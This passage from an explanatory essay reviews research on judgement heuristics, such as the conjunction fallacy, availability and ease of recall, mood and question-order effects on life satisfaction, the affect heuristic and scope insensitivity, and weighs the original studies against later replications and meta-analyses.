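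Separate groups each estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description. They did the same for James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family who had travelled to Asia to learn crafts. For James, the likely category was artists and the unlikely one was Republicans. Participants were also asked about one unrelated filler category in the first experiment, none in the second and five in the third. In the third, they ranked the fillers and the main item before giving numbers.

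Twenty years later, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reported a preregistered replication with 1,032 online participants and no fillers. The table gives the average estimates out of 100.

| Category | 2001, one filler | 2001, no fillers | 2001, five fillers | 2021, no fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linda: feminists | 58.1 | 47.7 | 47.9 | 58.4 |
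| Linda: bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Linda: both, with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Linda: both, with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |
| James: artists | 41.0 | 45.1 | 47.1 | 36.2 |
| James: Republicans | 28.9 | 19.8 | 12.7 | 18.4 |
| James: both, with "and" | 33.1 | 42.7 | 22.9 | 15.2 |
| James: both, with "and are" | 32.0 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 15.6 |

In the 2001 experiments, Kahneman's prediction held for Linda in the first and for both characters in the third, and Hertwig's held in the second. Without filler items, people made the conjunction error when the wording was "and" but not when it was "and are". For James, the estimate with "and" was nearly as high as the estimate for artists alone, which is what we would expect if many people had counted anyone who was either an artist or a Republican.

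Kahneman admitted that this second result surprised him. He suggested that fillers encourage people to compare Linda with stereotypes, whereas a single question leads them to read carefully enough to notice what "and are" means. Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one cause of the error, but objected to drawing conclusions from separate groups, citing Michael Birnbaum's finding that separate groups can rate 9 as larger than 221. That objection is weaker here, because "out of 100" means the same thing to every group. Hertwig also objected, more specifically, that the choice of fillers can create the error. The five fillers lowered the estimate for bank tellers and left the estimate for "and are" almost unchanged.

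The replication makes both Hertwig's and Kahneman's accounts of the second experiment doubtful. In the Linda problem, "and" and "and are" produced errors of nearly the same size (*d* = 0.49 and 0.50), and any difference between the phrases was too small to matter. Hertwig's account predicts a smaller error with "and are". Kahneman's later suggestion predicts that people who see no fillers will interpret "and are" correctly, but they did not.

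The error did not appear for James. People gave both conjunctions slightly lower estimates than "Republicans", as the rule requires. Chandrashekar and colleagues pointed out that James seemed less typical of artists than Linda did of feminists, and that he did not seem as unlikely to be a Republican as she did to be a bank teller. Adding "artist" therefore did less to make the description fit.

They proposed this after seeing the results, but the 2001 data are consistent with it. Across the eight comparisons in the table, "and are" produced an error in the four where the gap between the likely and unlikely categories was above 33 points, and in none where it was below 27. Some of that pattern is automatic, since a low estimate for bank tellers both widens the gap and is easier for the conjunction to exceed. Still, the error clearly depends on the example, and a result from Linda alone is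 weak evidence of how often people make it.

### Judging support instead of similarity

A description can be evidence for a conjunction and against one of its parts, even though the conjunction remains less probable than that part. Suppose 2 per cent of all women are bank tellers and 20 per cent are active feminists, and that the two are unrelated, so 0.4 per cent are both. Among women like Linda, suppose 1 per cent are bank tellers and 60 per cent are feminists, again unrelated, so 0.6 per cent are both. Linda's description then lowers the probability that she is a bank teller from 2 to 1 per cent, but raises the probability that she is a feminist bank teller from 0.4 to 0.6 per cent.

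Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2008), in *Probability, confirmation, and the conjunction fallacy*, proposed that people's answers follow this kind of support. On their account, people assess the evidence soundly but report that assessment when asked about probability, so the answer is still fallacious. This is also attribute substitution, with support instead of similarity as the heuristic attribute.

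Support and similarity are hard to separate in the Linda problem, partly because Tversky and Kahneman defined representativeness broadly. They counted an attribute as representative of a group if it was much more common there than elsewhere. In one of their surveys, 65 per cent of respondents said being divorced more than four times was more representative of a Hollywood actress than voting Democratic. In another group, 83 per cent said more actresses voted Democratic than had been divorced more than four times. The first group may have been judging what distinguishes actresses from other women, which is close to judging support.

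### Probability theory with random noise

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, suggested that people reason according to probability theory but make random errors when they recall examples. In their model, a person estimates a probability by counting remembered cases, and each case has a small chance, *d*, of being counted wrongly. If the true proportion is *p*, the average estimate is:

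average estimate = (1 − 2*d*) × *p* + *d*

If *d* is 0.1, a true probability of 5 per cent gives an average estimate of 14 per cent, and a true probability of 4 per cent gives 13.2 per cent. Individual estimates scatter around these averages, which are so close that the estimate for a conjunction will often by chance exceed the estimate for its part.

The model explains why people misjudge some conjunctions more often than others. Tversky and Kahneman had asked whether it was more probable that a Mr F. had had a heart attack or that he had had one and was over 55. Of 115 students, 58 per cent chose the conjunction. When the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr G., the figure fell to 29 per cent. If 10 per cent of men have had a heart attack, 80 per cent of those men are over 55, and 30 per cent of all men are over 55, the conjunction has a probability of 8 per cent for Mr F. alone and 3 per cent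 for the two men. Noise can reverse the order of 10 and 8 much more easily than that of 10 and 3. The support account can also explain the difference, because a man's heart attack is evidence that he is older but not evidence about anyone else's age.

The noise model explains the Linda results less well. If every judgement is equally noisy, the average estimate for a conjunction cannot exceed the average for its part, and noise should lead people to rate the conjunction higher no more than about half the time. But 85 per cent of people chose the conjunction as more probable when they saw only the two statements, and in the 2021 replication the average estimate for feminist bank tellers was nearly twice that for bank tellers.

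The model could produce such results if conjunctions were noisier than single statements. With *d* at 0.2 for the conjunction and 0.1 for the part, the averages in the example become 22.4 and 14 per cent. *First steps to a constructor theory of cognition*, a 2019 paper, objects that there is no prior reason to assume this difference. It also objects that noise only pushes estimates strongly in one direction when the true probability is near 0 or 1, whereas people commit the fallacy in a wider range of cases.

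The two explanations make opposite predictions about which additions should cause the most errors. Linda almost certainly owns a toothbrush, but her description doesn't make this any more likely. "Linda is a bank teller and owns a toothbrush" is therefore almost as probable as "Linda is a bank teller", so noise should often reverse their order. If people instead judge how strongly the description supports each statement, adding the toothbrush should cause few errors and adding feminism many, even though Linda is more likely to own a toothbrush than to be a feminist.

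*On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy* (Tentori, Crupi and Russo, 2013) tested this difference in four studies by varying the probability of the added statement separately from the support it received. The fallacy consistently depended on support. This is evidence against random noise as the main cause, and against the idea that people average the probabilities of the two parts. It is much weaker evidence against similarity, because adding a probable but unsupported statement, such as that she owns a toothbrush, does not make a bank teller sound more like Linda either.

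## Letters and assertiveness: judging frequency by ease of recall

*Judgment under uncertainty* used the availability heuristic to explain judgements that resemblance cannot help with, such as whether more English words begin with K or have K as their third letter. The main evidence came from an earlier paper, *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973), which proposed that people try to think of both kinds of word and judge the kind that comes to mind more easily to be more common. Words that begin with K are easier to think of, but in a typical text about twice as many words have K as their third letter.

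Judging frequency by ease of recall usually works, because people meet common things more often and so recall them more easily. It fails when something other than frequency makes recall easier.

People can also sense how easy a search will be without completing it. Tversky and Kahneman gave students seven seconds to estimate how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could list in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average estimates correlated .93 with the average numbers students listed.

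### Letters and famous names

In the letter study, 152 people judged whether K, L, N, R and V each appear more often as the first or the third letter of a word, ignoring words of fewer than three letters, and estimated the ratio. All five are more common in the third position, but 105 people chose the first position for most of the letters, and the median estimate for every letter was 2 to 1 in favour of the first position. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same bias when each person judged only one letter, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce it.

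The letter experiment did not measure how easily people could think of the words, but another experiment in the same paper tested recall. Students heard a list naming 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. One group wrote down the names they remembered, recalling an average of 12.3 famous names and 8.4 of the others. A separate group of 99 judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

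The wording of a problem can determine which heuristic people use. Tversky and Kahneman showed 73 students a grid of six rows, each with five Xs and one O, and asked about paths that run from top to bottom through one symbol per row. Fifty-four thought that more paths had six Xs than had five Xs and one O, but about 33 per cent of paths have six Xs and 40 per cent have five Xs and one O. Other students were given a mathematically equivalent problem, in which six players each draw a card from a deck with five-sixths of the cards marked X and the rest marked O. Of these 82 students, 71 correctly judged five Xs and one O to be more common than six Xs. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that the grid led people to trace individual paths, and all-X paths are the easiest to trace, whereas the card problem led them to choose the result that most resembled the deck, which in this case was the right answer.

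### What happens with more letters

The psychologists Lola Lopes and Gregg Oden pointed out in 1991 that 12 of the 20 consonants are more common in the first position than in the third, and that the letter study had used only exceptions to this pattern. A person who knew the pattern but nothing about K could sensibly guess that K follows it.

Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, tested this idea and three others with 13 letters, including vowels. They worked in German and compared the first position with the second. To find out what availability predicts, they gave 131 students ten seconds to list as many words as they could with a given letter in each position, and timed how long 20 others took to think of one such word. By either measure, no letter was easier to find in the second position. People who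 judge by availability should therefore never say a letter is more common there.

Another possibility was that people keep track of letter frequencies as they read, but give estimates that are too close to the middle. Sedlmeier and his colleagues took the amount of compression from a 1953 experiment on letter frequencies:

estimated percentage in first position = actual percentage − 0.7 × (actual percentage − 50)

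A letter that is in the first position 20 per cent of the time should get an estimate of 41 per cent, and one that is there 90 per cent of the time should get 62 per cent.

This account fitted best in all three of their experiments. In the second, 390 students in Munich each judged a single letter. The correlation between predicted and actual estimates was .65 for compressed frequencies, .46 for guessing from vowels or consonants in general, .45 for speed of recall and .35 for number of words recalled. Four of the consonants, C, R, N and L, are more common in the second position in German, and the students' median estimate for the first position was no higher than 50 per cent for any of them. In the third experiment, students spent 90 seconds listing words for each of four letters before giving any estimates, which should have encouraged them to judge by recall. Their estimates for the first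 position rose slightly, but the order of the letters stayed the same.

These results are strong evidence against a general bias towards the first position, but they do not explain the 1973 answers. K is in the first position in about a third of the relevant words, so the formula predicts an estimate of 45 per cent, whereas the 2 to 1 ratio given in 1973 is equivalent to 67 per cent. Compression can move an estimate towards 50 per cent but not past it. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggested that Tversky and Kahneman's participants may have failed to ignore one- and two-letter words, but they conceded that few such words contain these five letters. A guess based on consonants in general comes closer to 67 per cent, though the German students did not seem to guess that way.

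Sedlmeier and his colleagues could find only one published replication in English, a one-page article by Peter White. White used the original five consonants and five that are more common in the first position. People judged eight of the ten correctly, including N, R and V, and were wrong only about K and L. The letter study's main result has held up poorly when researchers have used a wider range of letters, although the study is a textbook example of availability.

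### How much comes to mind, and how easily

"Availability" can mean the number of examples a person recalls or how easy it feels to recall them. Someone who remembers 12 famous women and 8 less famous men may compare those numbers or may notice that the women's names came more readily, and both lead to the same answer. If people only compare numbers, the heuristic is less interesting, because they are just generalising from the examples they remember.

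In *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990) separated the ease of recalling examples from the number recalled by asking some people for so many that recall became difficult. They asked 40 female students in Germany to describe 6 or 12 occasions on which they had behaved either assertively or unassertively, supposedly to help develop a relaxation course. Pretests had shown that most people could easily think of eight or nine examples but struggled to find more than ten. The students then rated their own assertiveness, insecurity and anxiety, and the researchers averaged the answers into a single score.

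Students who had just listed 12 of their own assertive acts rated themselves as less assertive than students who had listed 6, even though they had more evidence of being assertive. They may have judged by how hard it was to think of examples, and concluded that they couldn't be very assertive if examples were so hard to find. Two further experiments, with 158 and 78 students, repeated the design and varied whether people had a reason to disregard this feeling of difficulty.

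| Experiment and condition | 6 assertive acts | 12 assertive acts | 6 unassertive acts | 12 unassertive acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (scale of 1 to 10) | 6.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Second: told that others felt the opposite (1 to 9) | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Second: told that others felt the same (1 to 9) | 5.1 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Third: music could not explain the feeling (1 to 9) | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
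| Third: music could explain the feeling (1 to 9) | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 4.0 |

In the third experiment, the students listened to meditation music as they wrote. The researchers told some of them that it helped people remember assertive behaviour and others that it helped people remember unassertive behaviour. A student who found the task easy and believed the music was helping had a reason to ignore the ease. Among students who could attribute the ease or difficulty they felt to the music, the pattern reversed, and those who listed more assertive acts rated themselves as more assertive. This is the best evidence in the paper that the feeling itself influenced the ratings, because an explanation based only on what people recalled does not predict the reversal.

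One such explanation is that people who need 12 examples run out of good ones and end with weak ones. To check this, Schwarz and colleagues had judges rate how extreme the last two examples were for five students in each condition of the second experiment. The last examples on the long lists were at least as extreme as those on the short lists.

The statistical evidence was weaker than the neat pattern suggests. The first experiment had about ten people per condition, and its crossover did not reach the usual threshold for significance (*p* < .07). In the second, telling people how others had found the task made no significant difference. In the third, students did not find 12 examples significantly harder to recall than 6, although the experiment depended on that difference.

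Other researchers used the method widely. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) had people recall either 4 or 12 events from childhood. Those who recalled 12 were more likely to conclude that they had forgotten large parts of their childhood, even though they had remembered three times as many events. *Ease of Retrieval as Information* concerned a personality trait, but *The availability heuristic revisited* applied the idea to frequency. The 28 students in that study gave the lowest frequency estimates when they thought something irrelevant had made recall easier, and the highest when they thought it had made recall harder.

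### The meta-analysis

In *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined 582 results from 263 studies in which people listed few or many examples. Their main analysis covered 298 results from conditions meant to reproduce the original effect, in which people made judgements directly about what they had recalled. The average correlation between listing fewer examples and giving the predicted judgement was .25 (a *d* of about 0.5).

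Unpublished studies had found smaller effects than published ones, a sign of publication bias, so Weingarten and Hutchinson corrected for it in several ways. Adding the null results that seemed to be missing reduced the correlation to .16. Two other methods, which use the trend across studies of different sizes to estimate what an extremely large study would find, gave correlations of .10 and .19. They preferred .19, a *d* of about 0.4, based on the usual rule for choosing between those two methods.

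They also asked whether the feeling of ease explained the effect, using the 143 results for which researchers had recorded how easy people found the task. Ease accounted for about half of the effect (.114, with .105 left unexplained). The rest may arise because people who must list 12 examples also think of more counterexamples, or lose confidence in the examples they have found. Even the half credited to ease is uncertain, because the experimenters randomly assigned the number of examples but not how easy the task felt. A person who already feels unassertive may find assertive acts hard to remember for that reason.

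A few very large studies by David Yeager and Jon Krosnick, unpublished at the time, substantially lowered one of the averages. When Weingarten and Hutchinson weighted every result only by its precision, the average correlation was .14 with those studies and .24 without them.

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, a prominent critic of his field's methods, pursued this point in *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (Replication Index, 2021). He found that seven of the data points came from fewer than ten people each. Six of those were from a single dissertation on 198 children, whose results the meta-analysis had included in small pieces. When Schimmack gave larger samples more weight, the corrected effect fell to .006. He then collected 128 published tests, including newer ones, and again got a corrected average close to zero. Of these tests, 83 per cent reported a significant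 result. He estimated from the distribution of their *p*-values that only 8 per cent of all tests run, published or not, would have been significant.

Schimmack's correction can underestimate a real effect, and small studies sometimes find larger effects for legitimate reasons, such as a stronger manipulation. His reanalysis shows that the *d* of 0.4 depends heavily on statistical choices, but it can't show that the true effect is zero in every setting. Schimmack himself identified some experiments that might reflect real effects, including ones about shop prices and about the quality of people's own memories.

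### Direct replications

Large replications avoid most of these statistical problems. In 2019, Yeager and his colleagues published one with a nationally representative sample of 1,325 people, and the number of examples had no significant effect on rated assertiveness (*p* = .25). A sample of that size, split into two groups, would almost certainly have revealed an effect of *d* = 0.4. By Schimmack's account, the assertiveness experiment was the only one in a series of about a dozen that failed to replicate.

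Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer repeated the original experiment in 2021 with 661 people, more than 16 times the original number, and also found no effect on assertiveness ratings. They had run three other experiments, each with more than 300 people, on whether ease of recall affects eyewitnesses' confidence in identifying a suspect, and found no effect in any of them. People found the longer task harder in three of the four experiments, so most of the null results can't be due to the two tasks feeling equally hard.

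The assertiveness effect is therefore either absent or much smaller than the early experiments suggested. People may have settled views of their own character that a few minutes of difficult recall cannot change. Replication Index's *Loss of Confidence in the Ease-of-Retrieval Paradigm* adds that people often rate their personality in under five seconds, too quickly to search for a dozen examples. Ease of recall could still affect judgements about less familiar questions, but this needs to be tested in large preregistered studies. The replications do not undermine the famous-names result, because people could have made that mistake by comparing how many names they remembered.

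### Judging causes of death

Judging causes of death is a more practical test of availability, and here the number of remembered cases seems to matter. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues, people judged how often Americans died from various causes. Their judgements broadly followed the real death rates, but they overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also gave especially high estimates for some dramatic causes, such as homicide and tornadoes, and low ones for quieter causes, such as diabetes.

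The first of these errors is not good evidence for availability, because people who kept a rough but unbiased record of frequencies could also produce it. Sedlmeier and his colleagues found the same compression with letters. The errors about dramatic and quiet causes are better evidence, since compression alone would not lead people to give different estimates for two causes that kill equally often.

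Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, tested four explanations of how people decide which of two risks kills more people each year. Across three sets of risks, the explanations based on recalled cases and on compressed frequencies fitted people's choices best, and did almost equally well. The two are hard to tell apart because they usually predict the same answer. For example, most people know of more deaths from heart disease than from drowning, and heart disease does kill far more people.

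In a 2012 paper, Thorsten Pachur, Ralph Hertwig and Florian Steinmann compared how well recalled cases, media coverage and feelings of dread predicted people's judgements about risks. Deaths among people the participants knew predicted their judgements best overall, and media coverage added little. Feelings of dread mattered more when participants rated how risky something seemed than when they judged how many people it killed.

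## Dating, happiness and oil-soaked birds: answering by a feeling

People might answer a hard question by using a feeling other than ease of recall, such as dread, satisfaction or pity. Kahneman and Frederick illustrated their 2002 definition of heuristics with a survey that asked students how happy they were with their life in general. A full answer would cover health, work, family, money and much else, but people often answer such questions in under a minute, which is too little time to review all of it.

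### Asking about dating first

Strack, Martin and Schwarz gave the survey to American undergraduates and reported it in *Priming and communication* (1988). The two key questions were how often the students normally went on a date and how happy they were with their life in general. *Evaluating one's life* (Schwarz and Strack, 1988) gave the results for three versions, each with about 60 students. When the happiness question came first, the correlation between the two answers was −.12, indistinguishable from zero. When the dating question came first, it was .66.

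Correlations from 60 people are imprecise. The usual margin of error puts the first between about −.36 and .14 and the second between about .49 and .78. But these ranges are far apart, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Kahneman proposed that the dating question automatically makes students feel good or bad about that part of their life, and that they still have this feeling when they reach the happiness question and use it as their answer. If he was right, substitution happens well beyond judgements of probability. It would also extend beyond a few permanent substitutes such as similarity, because an experimenter can create a new one by asking an ordinary question first. Kahneman took the result, along with a similar one about marriage, as a sign that people often make such improvised substitutions.

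In the third version, the dating question again came first, but an introduction told students that the survey would cover two areas of life that might matter for their overall well-being. The correlation fell to .15. Schwarz, Strack and Mai found the same pattern in 1991 when they asked people about their marriage and life satisfaction.

| Order of questions | Dating and happiness | Marriage and life satisfaction |
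|---|---|---|
| General question first | −.12 | .32 |
| Specific question first | .66 | .67 |
| Specific question first, after a joint introduction | .15 | .18 |

Schwarz and Strack attributed the drop to the norms of conversation. Someone who has just answered "How is your wife?" will take "How is your family?" to mean the rest of the family. Similarly, students who saw the two questions as a pair may have taken the second to be about the rest of their life. When the researchers explicitly asked about aspects of life other than marriage, the correlation was .20, close to the .18 in the table, so people can leave out the earlier topic if they see a reason to.

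Even taken at face value, the correlation of .66 is weaker evidence for substitution than the Tom W. rankings, because the survey only asked students how often they went on dates, while the supposed heuristic attribute is how they felt about their love life. Schwarz and Strack (1999), in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, favoured a milder explanation that also fits the result. They proposed that people think of a few parts of their life, starting with whatever comes to mind first, and stop when they have enough for an answer. A student who has just thought about dating will give it too much weight, but may still consider other things. When people in the marriage study first answered questions about their job and leisure as well, the correlation with marital satisfaction was only .46.

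### Larger tests of question order

Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi combined the available studies of question order in a 2005 meta-analysis. Schimmack summarised it in *A Critical Review of Schwarz and Strack's (1999) "Reports of Subjective Well-Being"*, a post on his blog Replication Index. On average, earlier questions had only a small effect on judgements of life satisfaction, and the results varied from study to study. The only very strong effects were for questions about dating and marriage, and both came from studies Strack had worked on.

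Schimmack also thought the marriage result was hard to reconcile with Schwarz and Strack's own theory. They had written that an earlier question should matter only if it brings up something people would not have considered anyway. A person going through a divorce, for example, will think about their marriage whether or not a survey mentions it, and many happily married people presumably will too. A rise in the correlation from .32 to .67 would mean that many people had ignored their marriage when they answered the general question first.

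Many Labs 2, a project in which many laboratories repeated well-known experiments, later included the marriage question. According to Replication Index, more than 7,000 people took part, and the results showed a small effect in the opposite direction from the original.

Some question-order effects do hold up in large surveys. Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, examined a survey that asked a random selection of Americans political questions before asking them to rate their own lives. Those asked the political questions first gave lower ratings. Among people who had just been asked about the country's direction, ratings were lower only for those who disapproved of it, which suggests that their annoyance carried over. Gallup noticed the problem in early 2009 and added a question after the political ones about whether people were satisfied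 with their personal life. According to the World Happiness Report (2013), this reduced the effect by over 80 per cent.

This could be substitution, in which people report their feelings about politics as feelings about their life. But they might also reasonably think that living in a badly run country makes their life worse, and not have considered it until asked. The extra question would reduce the effect in either case. The effect is also not typical of long interviews. *The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments*, which used repeated ratings from the same interviews, reports that topics raised along the way had only small effects on the final rating.

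The dating study is therefore no longer good evidence that people commonly judge their whole life by one part of it. At most, an earlier question sometimes shifts the answer slightly.

### Moods and the weather

Schwarz and the psychologist Gerald Clore had already argued that people judge their whole life partly by their mood at the time. *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983) reported two experiments. In the first, they put 61 undergraduates in a good or bad mood by having them describe a happy or sad event from their own lives, and gave some of them an irrelevant explanation for how they felt.

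Schwarz and Clore (2003) later wrote that this design deliberately favoured a rival theory, that moods affect judgements through the thoughts and memories that accompany them. On that theory, a sad memory should still make people judge their lives more negatively, even if they blame their sadness on something else. But if people treat the sadness itself as information about their lives, another explanation for it should remove the effect. The 1983 paper reported this result for bad moods but not for good ones.

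In the second experiment, an assistant telephoned students at the University of Illinois on sunny or rainy days. She said nothing about the weather, mentioned it in passing, or described it as a subject of the study. The 84 participants were divided among the six combinations of weather and introduction, about 14 in each. When she said nothing about the weather, students rated their satisfaction with life about 1.7 points lower on rainy days, on a ten-point scale. When she brought up the weather in either way, the difference disappeared.

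The effect was implausibly large, at about one standard deviation. The behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn noted in *Rain & Happiness* (2015) that the gap between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse is about 1.5 points on the same scale. He also cited two large studies that found no effect. One matched 90,000 responses from an Australian household survey to local weather records, and the other, by Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless, used about a million responses from Americans.

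These surveys may not be a fair test of the 1983 result, because they covered the whole year, while Schwarz and Clore had picked days when the weather should affect mood most, including the first sunny days after a long grey spell. Simonsohn replied that the original effect came from low ratings on the rainy days, which came several days into a wet period and so were not unusual. Lucas and Lawless had also looked at unseasonable days and at days when the weather differed from that of the days before, and found no larger effect.

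Survey respondents also answer many other questions before they rate their lives, and by then might have attributed their mood to something else. But the Illinois students had plenty of chances to do the same, since they had been awake for hours in the rain or sunshine before the call. The Australian sample was more varied, but this did not make an effect harder to detect. Its ratings had a standard deviation of 1.52, compared with about 1.69 in the experiment, and the survey interviewed people repeatedly, so the same person could be compared on different days.

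Schwarz made a better objection in an email to Simonsohn. The experiment was about people misreading the source of their mood, but the surveys did not measure mood. If rain hardly affects how people feel, a survey could find no effect of rain on life satisfaction even if mood strongly influences it. Simonsohn accepted that the theory might still be right. But if the weather has so little effect on mood, it is hard to see how the experiment found such a large difference with about 14 students in each condition.

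Experiments that change people's moods directly are a better test of the theory. In *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being* (2017), Yap and colleagues reported nine such experiments, some of them close replications of earlier studies and others new tests of the same idea. Their samples were considerably larger than the originals. Most showed no significant effect of mood on life satisfaction, and the significant effects were much smaller than those reported earlier.

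One later experiment seems to support Schwarz and Clore. O'Donnell, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Life satisfaction and happiness in patients shielding from the COVID-19 global pandemic*, telephoned 200 kidney transplant patients who were isolating at home. The 114 who were first asked how the pandemic was making them feel rated their satisfaction with life about 1.0 points higher than the other 86. The researchers concluded that the question led patients to attribute their low mood to the pandemic and so discount it when judging their lives.

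But these patients also rated their happiness *at that moment* 0.64 points higher. Finding a cause for a bad mood should change what a person concludes from it, but not necessarily the mood. Perhaps having someone ask how they felt cheered up patients who had been alone for weeks. The experiment did not vary their mood, so it can't separate these explanations.

*Affect and satisfaction time dependency* (2024), which repeatedly sampled people's feelings, found a substantial overlap between current feelings and judgements of satisfaction, but its design could not show which caused the other. Using feelings to judge satisfaction is not necessarily a mistake. Schimmack argued in *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being* (2025) that many people judge their lives partly by how much pleasure and pain they have experienced. For them, past feelings are part of what the question is about. People make an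 error only when they substitute today's mood for months or years of experience, and the larger experiments suggest that they do this much less than the 1983 results implied.

### The affect heuristic

Psychologists call a feeling that something is good or bad "affect". The American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues proposed that people often use this feeling to answer more complicated questions, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic. Someone asked about the risks of nuclear power may answer according to how much they dislike it, and someone asked how well an industry will perform may answer according to how much they like its products. Kahneman wrote that the idea was probably the most important development in research on heuristics for decades. He thought psychologists had been slow to notice it because the early heuristics programme was reacting against a tendency to blame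 all bias on emotion.

The main prediction is that people who judge risks and benefits by a single feeling will think that whatever they like has high benefits and low risks. In reality, the dangerous activities that people tolerate often have large benefits, since otherwise there would be little reason to tolerate them. Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson tested the prediction in 2000. When they told people that a technology was very beneficial, people tended to judge it less risky, though they had learned nothing about its risks. Time pressure strengthened the negative relationship between judged risk and judged benefit, as expected if people rely more on feelings when they have less time to think.

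This finding has held up better than the ones about dating and weather. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendić and colleagues repeated the experiment on information about risks and benefits in two large studies and again found a strong negative relationship between judged risk and judged benefit. One effect did not replicate, as telling people that a technology had few benefits did not make them think it riskier. The results show that people's judgement of one property influences their judgement of another, but this could come from a general impression that the technology is "good", without much emotion.

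Kahneman and Ilana Ritov found a similar overlap in a 1994 study of 37 public causes. The causes ranked in much the same order whether people were asked about their importance, how much to donate, political support for action or the moral satisfaction of giving. Kahneman saw these answers as one emotional response expressed on four different scales. The similar rankings are less striking than those in the Tom W. study, because it makes sense to give more money and support to causes that matter more. The affect heuristic is an error only if people overlook something that should have changed their answer, such as how much good the money would do.

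### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Economists sometimes put a value on things that nobody sells, such as clean lakes or wild birds, by asking people in a survey how much they would pay for them. In a 1993 study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked how much households would pay to keep migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds. They gave separate groups different figures for how many birds would be saved.

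| Birds saved | Average amount per household | Amount per bird |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

People may reasonably refuse to pay a hundred times as much for a hundred times as many birds, because they have limited money and other causes to support. *Estimating a constant WTP for a QALY*, a study of how people value health, distinguishes a strict standard, under which people should pay roughly in proportion to the amount for small changes, from a weaker one, under which they need only pay more for a larger amount. The bird survey came close to failing even the weaker standard.

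Kahneman's explanation is that people picture a single bird, soaked in oil and unable to escape, and convert their feeling about it into dollars. He called this a prototype heuristic, in which people judge a whole set by a typical member. The total value of saving the birds is a sum that grows with each bird, but the feeling about a typical bird works like an average, so it is equally strong for 2,000 birds or 200,000. On this account, the mistake resembles the neglect of base rates in the Tom W. study.

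Economists who use these surveys had other explanations. The questionnaire had also described the birds as a share of the whole population, and the three shares ranged from much less than 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. A respondent who cared about the survival of the species could sensibly see little difference between them. Other respondents may have doubted that the measure would save the stated number, or treated the question as a request for a donation to a good cause. In 1997 the economist Richard Carson reviewed more than 30 such comparisons and found that in most of them people were willing to pay more for the larger amount. People are therefore not always insensitive to quantity, though they can be willing to pay more for a larger amount and still respond far too little to the difference.

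Kahneman and Jack Knetsch, however, found a similar result in Toronto, where people would pay almost as much to clean up the lakes in one small part of Ontario as to clean up every lake in the province. The objection about tiny percentages does not apply to the lake study.

More recent surveys have given mixed results. *Public preferences for ecological indicators used in Everglades restoration* estimated what people would pay for three levels of several environmental goods in Florida.

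| Good | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | $31.83 | $53.67 | $53.79 |
| Alligators | $11.80 | $4.65 | $10.22 |
| Water | $50.35 | $85.63 | $107.41 |

The value rose throughout for water, rose and then levelled off for birds, and followed no clear order for alligators. People may have thought the middle level was enough birds, so the flat part is not necessarily an error. People in the survey also chose between options with different levels and costs, which makes quantity hard to overlook.

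Kahneman expected people to answer differently when they saw several quantities together. He thought people consider quantity if they know it, remember that it matters and notice that their first reaction has left it out, and that seeing several quantities helps with all three. In experiments where each person judged several quantities, people typically made a small adjustment for quantity, about the same size whatever the item. But if someone cares three times as much about one species as another, saving twice as many should add three times as much value for the favoured species. People would produce the observed pattern if they started from a feeling about each species and then made a small correction for quantity, whereas diminishing concern for extra animals would not produce it by itself.

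The original bird survey did not measure what people pictured or how it made them feel, so it is better evidence of insensitivity to quantity than of Kahneman's explanation for it. *Threatened Bird Valuation in Australia*, a 2014 survey, reports that people with a strong emotional response to birds were generally willing to pay more than people who simply liked seeing them. This fits the affect heuristic, but people may also respond emotionally to birds because they value them.

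Other experiments give stronger support to the idea that people replace a sum with an average. Christopher Hsee asked people to price dinnerware in a clearance sale. One set had 24 pieces in good condition. The other had the same 24 plus 16 more, of which 7 were good and 9 broken. People who saw only one set offered an average of $33 for the smaller and $23 for the larger, while people who saw both offered more for the larger. Limited budgets and diminishing value cannot explain why people offered less for a set with more usable pieces, though some may have taken the broken ones as a sign of poor quality. John List found the same reversal with sets of baseball cards in a real market.

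People also tend to judge a past experience by its typical or most vivid moments, with little regard for how long it lasted. Kahneman and Donald Redelmeier asked patients to rate their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, which took between 4 and 66 minutes, and then rate the whole procedure afterwards. The final rating correlated .67 with the average of the pain at the worst moment and at the last one, but only .03 with the length of the procedure. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues combined the research on such judgements in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (2022). They found that the effect of the peak and the end was large, held up across many conditions and was stronger than the effect of duration.

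## The bat and the ball: do people notice the substitution?

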